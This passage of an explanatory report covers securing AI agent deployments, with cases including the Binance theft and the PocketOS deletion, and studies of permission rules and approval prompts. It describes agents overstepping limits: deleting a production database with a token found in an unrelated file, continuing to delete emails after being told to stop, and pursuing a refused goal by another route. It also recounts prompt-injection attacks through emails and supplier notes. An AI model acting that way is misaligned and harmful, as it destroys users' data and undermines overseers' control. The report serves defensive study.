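In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a company that did not exist. When he downloaded their coding test to his work computer, he also downloaded their malware. On 20 October, Muncaster writes, the attackers used this computer to access an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. One of these colleagues was the engineer from June. His new computer held a token that let anyone who had it deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a script against the service that authorises payments. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they took 233 million units of the currency XRP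 from five wallets within four minutes.

Muncaster does not say which AI tool was involved, where its model ran, or whether the attackers gave it instructions or only exploited the access it already had. The theft is therefore not evidence for or against private models. It does show that an intruder can get from one employee's computer to another's through an internal tool. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

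Binance's co-CEO, Yi He, said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions while introducing AI that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Yahoo Finance, adds that she said overly broad access for internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, although the final technical cause was still unknown. That is plausible, but the account is second-hand and predates the three outside audits that Binance has commissioned.

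Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he points out that the fake recruiter, the poisoned download and the overly broad deployment permission would all have worked without AI. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report that they ran something harmful while job hunting. Binance has since tested its staff with simulated attacks, and InternetUA reports that seven employees who failed were warned that they could lose their jobs if they failed again. Such warnings may make people more careful, but they could also make them slower to admit a mistake.

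### Securing an installation step by step

The following order starts with the measures that take minutes and shut out the largest number of people.

The deployer should begin by closing network access, so that the gateway and any model server accept connections only from the machine they run on. Datawhale's tutorial shows how to check this, and OpenClaw includes an audit command that reports risky settings. To use the agent from elsewhere, the project recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login. Closing access keeps strangers away from the control panel but doesn't protect against a hostile email, a bad skill or a malicious link in the owner's browser. The longform.social article points out that an installation that no longer appears in internet scans still has the same powers as before.

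If the gateway has been open, the deployer should assume that someone has copied the credentials and replace them all. An intruder will still know anything they learned about the people involved, as the events at Binance in June showed.

The next step is authentication, which should cover local connections too, because a misconfigured proxy can make anyone's connection look local. The messaging channels need it as much as the control panel does. On most channels, OpenClaw now replies to an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. This stops outsiders from giving the agent orders directly. Authentication fails if someone steals the token or takes over an approved user's computer, as happened at Binance.

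Authentication also does not isolate approved users from each other. OpenClaw's security is designed for one trusted person, or one group whose members trust each other, per gateway. OpenClaw advises users who do not trust each other to run separate gateways with separate credentials, preferably on separate machines. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages between conversations and between messaging services. A company that puts a single agent in a shared channel should therefore expect that any member of the channel may be able to obtain whatever the agent can read.

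The third task is to isolate the machine. Kaspersky advises using a spare computer or a rented server, never the main home computer or a work machine, and cutting it off from the rest of the network. Any damage done by an attacker or the agent itself then stays on a machine that holds little of value. A container on the main computer is weaker protection, since one of the flaws from January allowed an escape from OpenClaw's container sandbox. Isolation doesn't protect accounts the owner connects to the agent, so an agent on a spare laptop can still send embarrassing messages from its owner's real email address.

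The deployer should store credentials outside any file the agent can read. In one of the MITRE cases, a researcher found the keys to several connected services in OpenClaw's configuration file. Kaspersky describes another test, in which the head of Archestra.AI sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox linked to the agent. He then asked the agent to check the mail, and it handed over a private key from the computer. If a separate program holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, the agent has no key to reveal. It can still misuse any service it has permission to use, so each credential should also allow as little as possible. Giving the agent its own accounts, such as a new messaging account with no contacts, reduces what a thief can gain.

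The deployer should then vet the add-ons by reading each skill's instructions and code before installation, scanning them, and rejecting any skill that requires a further download from an unknown source. Vetting would have stopped the "AuthTool" campaign. It is less reliable against well-hidden instructions, and it covers only the version reviewed, so each update needs vetting too. The safest choice is to install few skills, because each one runs with the agent's full privileges.

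Updating the software fixes known vulnerabilities. An audit in late January found 512 in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. Techzine reports that the release of 29 January fixed three serious flaws, including the malicious-link attack, but that most of the exposed installations were still running older versions. One round of updates was not enough. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a security notice from July, describes another flaw, which could make the gateway send its own credentials to a local address chosen by the model. Updates cannot correct a careless setting or stop a model from following instructions in a hostile email. The deployer should get updates directly from the project, since the first infection at Binance came from a fake installer in a search result.

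The last task is to keep logs that the agent cannot alter. OpenClaw's transcripts are on the same machine as the agent, which can edit files there, so an intruder who controls the agent may be able to rewrite the history. The deployer can prevent this by sending a copy of each entry to another machine, where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. Underhill recommends recording outgoing connections, file access and commands, which reveal more than the agent's own messages do. A log does not prevent attacks by itself and is useful only if somebody reads it. At Binance, nine days passed between the misuse of the AI tool and the theft, which would have been enough time to act on a suspicious entry.

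## Limiting what the agent can do

The thieves at Binance got as far as they did because a single token carried broad permissions. An agent that finds such a token can do damage with it even without an attacker. A deployer can tell the agent not to do this or can make it impossible, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction, such as "never delete anything without asking", is text that the model reads, and it makes some actions less likely. An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, the harness blocks a tool call, the operating system denies access to a file, or an online service rejects a credential. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the same distinction: written instructions affect what the model attempts, while only the harness enforces the permission rules.

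An agent may break an instruction because the model disregards it or because the model no longer receives it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. In 56 of them the model did not follow an explicit instruction, and sometimes it acknowledged the instruction and went ahead anyway. In 28 reports the instruction had dropped out of the model's input, because harnesses shorten the record of a long session. A better model would not fix that, since it still wouldn't receive the instruction. The reports can't be used to estimate how often models obey, because people don't file reports when an agent follows its instructions.

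Telling a running agent to stop also doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Enforced limits fail too, often because they block one way of doing something but leave another open. In 77 of the reports that Zhong's group collected, the harness had rules for its own file tools that did not cover the command line. An agent that could not open a file with the reading tool could print the same file with the command `cat`. Limits therefore work better the closer they are to what they protect. A harness that filters commands can check only their wording, while the operating system can check which file a command opens, and the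 company that hosts a database can check every request to delete it.

### Limits outside the model

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that its holder may act. The deployer can limit what it permits, which data it covers and how long it lasts. The agent that files travel expenses, for example, could have a credential that lets it create draft claims for one employee but not approve them, and that expires the same evening. If the agent misreads its task or follows instructions planted in a doctored receipt, the service still refuses any action the credential doesn't permit. An expiry date mainly protects against forgotten credentials.

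Coding agents normally run with all the rights of the person who started them. A separate account lets the deployer give the agent fewer rights. It also distinguishes the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs. During an incident, the deployer can close the agent's account without locking the employee out. None of this helps if the agent can read the employee's passwords on a shared disk.

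A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. The operating system usually enforces it, so it applies to every command the agent runs. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached beyond the agent's project, for example to system files or access keys. A sandbox around the project folder could have prevented much of that harm. It would have done little about the other 58%, where the agent damaged files that it had to be able to change for its task.

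Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as tests that need a file from elsewhere on the computer. Several harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people switch the sandbox off. Giving the sandbox access to the one folder the work needs is safer. The sandbox should also restrict network addresses, because limits on local files don't stop a request to delete something in the cloud.

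The bank or payment service should enforce the spending cap, for instance through a prepaid card, so that the agent cannot raise it. A cap limits the loss, but it can still allow an unwanted purchase and block a wanted one. In the simulated day that Yan designed, the user wants a $35 ride to the airport, and the agent also tries to buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A card with $40 on it would cover the ride and neither extra. But in one of the two versions of the day, the agent tries to buy the insurance first, which would leave too little for the ride. The deployer also needs a separate cap on the model's usage fees, in case an agent repeats a failing step all night.

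Software teams keep a test system, called staging, apart from the production system that customers use. An agent's mistakes in staging do little harm, provided that nothing in staging gives access to production. The two systems therefore need separate credentials and storage, not just separate names.

When prevention fails, the deployer needs a backup that the agent could not reach. In the study by Zhong's group, 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in partial or total permanent loss. Many programmers rely on Git, which records successive versions of their code. But Git keeps that history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, and it skips files the user has told it to ignore.

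Another remedy is to hold back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that does this for every change, and tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Backups and delays can't undo a password leak, so the deployer has to block access to secrets beforehand.

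### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day, when he still believed that three months of data were gone.

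By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Instructions were the only safeguard against that decision. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his project's own forbade destructive actions. However, the rule that the agent later quoted may not have covered the deletion, because it prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

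The agent then needed a credential for the deletion, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. A sandbox that blocked access to the file would have stopped the agent here, as would a separate account without access to the developer's files. Crane does not say where the file was. If it was in the project folder, an ordinary project sandbox would have left it readable, and the only effective safeguard would have been to store the token where the agent could not access it.

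Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disputes part of this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the PocketOS token had the widest scope available, but he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

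A token limited to staging should have been unable to delete a production volume. But if Crane needed the token for his live domains, he would have had to give it access to production, and none of the token types Abdelwahab lists blocks deletion while allowing everything else. An expiry date would have protected him more reliably, because changing a domain takes minutes and the token could have expired soon afterwards.

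The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds, too little time for anyone following the log to react. Railway required no confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume in its web dashboard could undo the deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee explains this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's volume, which was deleted on 13 April. Applying the same 48-hour delay to programs' requests would have made the PocketOS deletion reversible. A sandbox that blocked Railway's address would have stopped the request. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it, which is why Crane asks for approval by text message or email.

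The backups disappeared with the database because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. A daily copy stored with another provider, behind a password the agent did not have, would have reduced the loss to a day.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post says customers were already operating again from the old copy, with large gaps in the data.

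Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and restored the data from them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the restoration took about an hour. PocketOS recovered its data because the agent could not reach these backups, but Crane had not arranged them and could not count on them.

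Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, citing this incident as the reason in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to make each token's scope clearer. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it is too strong, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Anthropic had not yet replied to Live Science when *'I violated every principle I was given'* appeared.

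That article's headline comes from the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Live Science cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the "confession" is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The recorded request and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and they show things a deployer can change.

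### Writing standing rules

A standing rule settles in advance whether the harness allows a kind of action, asks a person about it or refuses it. In Claude Code, each rule names a tool and may add a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` is the command line, and an asterisk stands for any text. A programmer might write these three:

- Allow `Bash(npm test *)`, which runs the project's tests.
- Ask about `Bash(git push *)`, which sends code changes to a shared server.
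- Never `Read(./.env)`, which opens a file where developers often keep passwords.

Two rules can match the same action, and products differ in which one they apply. Claude Code checks the "never" rules first, then "ask", then "allow". Codex applies the most restrictive rule that matches, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In OpenCode's *Permissions*, the documentation of an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule wins. The agent software from Docker checks "never", then "allow", then "ask". Suppose a deployer allows all git commands but adds a rule to ask before any push:

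| Product | Which rule takes priority | What happens to a push |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Never, then ask, then allow | The harness asks |
| Codex | The most restrictive match | The harness asks |
| OpenCode | The last match in the list | The harness asks only if the "ask" rule comes after the "allow" rule |
| Docker Agent | Never, then allow, then ask | The push runs without a prompt |

A team that copies its rules from one product to another can therefore lose a safeguard without seeing an error message. Exceptions also cause problems. In Claude Code, a narrow "allow" rule cannot override a broad "never" rule, so the deployer has to write a narrower prohibition. In Codex, an "allow" rule lets a command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox, so one careless rule removes both protections. Codex does let the deployer attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not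 match, and it checks them when it loads the rule.

A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a Python script from deleting the same files, because the harness checks only a command's wording. Anthropic states that such a rule is not a security boundary and refers users to the sandbox. Lecture slides from UT Austin sensibly suggest using the sandbox to limit what the agent can reach and the rules to set when it has to pause.

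People who do not program need rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", so software has to work out which tools delete things. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a test with simulated "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

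*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully achieves all three qualities it looked for: little effort for the user, rules with an exact formal meaning, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. The paper also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

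Permission controls were sometimes missing or did not work as labeled. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. These products change quickly and may behave differently now. A deployer can check by setting a rule, asking the agent to break it on a harmless file, and seeing whether the harness intervenes.

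### How people use standing rules

Even perfectly enforced rules protect people only to the extent that they are willing to commit to them. Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry and kept 113 in the analysis. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day, as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or announcing the trip in a public post.

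Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

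| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An automated reviewer, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Every group allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the first two groups did not block more overreach simply by refusing more of everything. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save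 time.

The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to allow or block actions outright. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 triggered prompts. People approved 133 of those, so about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

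Private information is the clearest example. None of the agent's tasks that day required it, so a "never" rule would not have hindered its work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed. The 23 could not have known in advance that no task would require private data, and "ask" probably seemed the careful choice.

The reason the rules group approved 67% of its overreach prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action, is less clear. People inclined to refuse may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompts, leaving more willing people to answer them. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the rules group blocked less overreach even when automatic refusals are counted. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, but the study did not test this.

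The result for automated review also depends on the participants' answers. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to them, so the ones that ran did so because a participant approved them.

Approving an overreaching action was not necessarily a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what participants wanted. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many may have welcomed the help. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they felt about examples of such actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of these they approved it.

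The participants risked no money or data of their own, and most finished in about 11 minutes, so they may have been more permissive than they would be at home. The four categories were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride the user had requested, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. The groups differed in when people decided as well as in who wrote the rules, so the study cannot isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them widens the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group to 25 points, but leaves only 16 people in the rules group. The study had no formal ethics review, because Yan had no access to a review board.

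Narrower rules would probably let people decide more in advance. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose an "allow" rule for that person, while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. A deployer can start by forbidding actions that the task never requires, since the agent can still do its job without them. An agent that files travel expenses doesn't need to delete a claim or open the payroll, so the deployer can set both to "never" from the first day and should also exclude them from the agent's credential.

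## Asking a person to approve each action

An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is about to act, when someone has to answer a permission prompt. The protection this gives the deployer depends on what that person can learn from the prompt and how much attention they have left for it.

### What the approver sees

Most products ask the user to approve one command or call at a time, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares 15 production systems. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code changes at the end. Codex asks for approval when an action would leave its sandbox, and the user can approve that kind of action once or for the whole session, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains.

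People often can't tell much about a command's consequences from its text. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex, which a user had asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, so a user who accepted to save time could have approved later edits to other files too. Short, routine-looking commands can be just as opaque. Anyone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, is approving whatever the script contains.

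The approver has to work out what the command will do, whether the task calls for it and whether any damage could be repaired. Sometimes they also need to remember what happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to build its report from the individual invoice rows instead. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor that file, `report.csv`. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful person who saw only this request would probably approve it.

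### Confirming an action or changing it

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two ways to involve a person. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them with an assistant that books employees' leave. With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed request and chooses Confirm or Reject. If they confirm, the agent submits it.

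With "return of control", the agent passes its proposed values to the company's own application, which displays them in a form. An employee who notices that the leave would start on a Sunday can correct the date. The application then submits the request itself and reports the result to the agent. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* describes this step in detail.

Return of control is more useful when a request is nearly right, because a person who can only confirm or reject it has to accept the small error or explain the task again. But the company has to build the form and repeat any checks the agent made. In Amazon's example, the agent checks that the employee has five days of leave before proposing three. If the employee changes the three to 100, the agent does not check again, so the application must. AWS gives no figures on whether people catch more errors in a form, but the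 extra work seems reasonable for payments and other requests with a few values that a person can verify. For example, an employee filing expenses could correct a misread amount shown next to the photo of the receipt.

After a refusal, an agent may try to reach the same goal another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but continued by another method, and he could not tell whether it was still complying with his refusals. Users often want an agent to find another method, for instance when it can finish the task without opening a password file. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If a tool lacks this choice, the user can explain the refusal to the agent, and should add an enforced limit if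 the refusal is meant to last.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large experiment on how well people screen commands. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

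The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions, and it stopped 937, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those. They stopped only six commands that the reviewer allowed, which leaves 110 that neither stopped.

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so adding a person's check to the reviewer's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

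Anthropic reports that testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to spot. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before they had answered many prompts.

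The test environment probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a study would cause real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being assessed, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than the plausible mistakes agents usually make. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so 13.6% is not a good estimate of what a developer would catch on a real project.

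Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that justified making that product the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands. If they resembled those Anthropic had designed the reviewer to block, the 89% is too favorable. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands each side would have stopped, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every danger. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, accepts that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11%. Still, for obvious dangers, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a moderate bias to explain.

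Anthropic also compared the two methods on real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This partly answers the objection about the artificial environment. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

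### How people answer prompts at work

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. This figure alone does not show that they are inattentive, because careful and careless users can have similar approval rates when few requests are dangerous. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous, a person who rejects only those ten approves 99%, one percentage point less than someone who approves every request without reading it.

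A high approval rate is normal when most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which cannot get bored, approves around 99% of the requests it receives. To detect inattention, someone has to count the dangerous requests people approve, as the experiment did.

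Anthropic's data contains other signs of it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything. Many have also stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see.

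In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing Python is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs.

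When a user clicks "don't ask again", an approval given out of fatigue may become a standing rule. The practitioners in Salerno's study described approving familiar prompts without reading them, especially under deadlines. One worried about permissions at first but saw so many similar requests that he "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software could propose "allow" rules based on past approvals, unless the user deliberately decides whether to accept the proposed rule.

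Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share is probably higher. Respondents also said they checked some requests more carefully, with 76.6% doing so when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. Giving these requests more attention is sensible, but it works only if the prompt makes the danger clear.

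In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access. Such access is safe enough for ordinary files, but once an agent has read a secret, nobody can undo it. Most respondents seem aware of this risk, since 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

People who carefully check an agent's code may still approve its actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, such as running privileged commands or accessing the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, too close to count as a difference. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving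 a trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards cannot replace reviewing the action.

Of the surveyed developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot establish why, and its sample was not representative, but it gives little support to the idea that telling staff about past incidents will make them read prompts.

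Careless approval has also contributed to damage. Zhong's group analysed 290 public reports of file damage and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, an action was approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to make an informed decision, and some reports belong to both groups. One person switched off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

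Harness failures contributed to 218 of the reports and model failures to 168, so poor review was the least common of the three causes. The collection contains few successes, because people rarely report that a prompt saved a file, so it cannot show how often prompts work or whether switching them off is more dangerous than answering them badly.

### When a prompt works

Asking less often is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. But the number of prompts only partly explains how much reviewers miss. The people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did even early in a session. Excluding the phone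 call to the airport, which most of them approved, they blocked 68%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so participants regularly had a reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts, and people may stop looking for dangerous commands if they almost never find one. The two studies also had different participants and definitions of a bad action, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. In Yan's study, an automated reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to ten for one group, but that group did not block more overreach. Deployers that reduce the number of prompts should therefore also improve the remaining ones.

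Hossain and colleagues compared four designs for an approval prompt. They divided 80 volunteers among the designs and had each person judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in plain words. In the invoice case, volunteers with the fourth design read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor.

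| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

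Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the last two designs differed by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The fullest prompt took twice as long to answer as the simplest, and participants found it considerably more tiring. Few people would tolerate it for every command, so prompts this detailed are practical only if they are rare.

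Even the best design let through almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, although the participants had nothing else to do and half the requests were forbidden. It did no better than the log when the breach depended on several steps in sequence. The participants also saw correct statements of the consequences, but in practice software would have to work these out. A clear but wrong summary could be worse than none if it persuades people not to look further. In a separate test, Hossain's monitoring software detected 89.2% of the violations.

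Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether an action can be undone and how. The practitioners they interviewed already think about this, and one relied on backups and version history to make deletions less risky. None of the experiments covered here measured whether a label such as "can be undone" leads to better decisions, and a false label would do harm. The label would have been false for the PocketOS deletion, because the cloud provider's 48-hour delay did not yet cover deletion requests from programs.

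Reversibility is more reliable as a way to decide which actions need a prompt at all. YoloFS, the file system from Zhong's group, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for access that the existing rules do not cover, such as an attempt to read a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user. In the receipts example, the agent could likewise draft claims without asking, because the employee can correct them, and ask only before it submits one.

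Asking about a plan before the first step has a similar advantage, because one decision covers many actions, and the person can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands, perhaps because a plan describes the work in terms they can judge. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another method, so the rate does not show that they notice dangers in plans. Nobody has yet repeated the 1,053-tester experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

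Approving a plan also does not cover actions the agent improvises later. A plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. The harness therefore needs to request approval again when the agent deviates from the plan. In Wu's survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check with them before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Salerno's group cites an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early error can spoil every later step.

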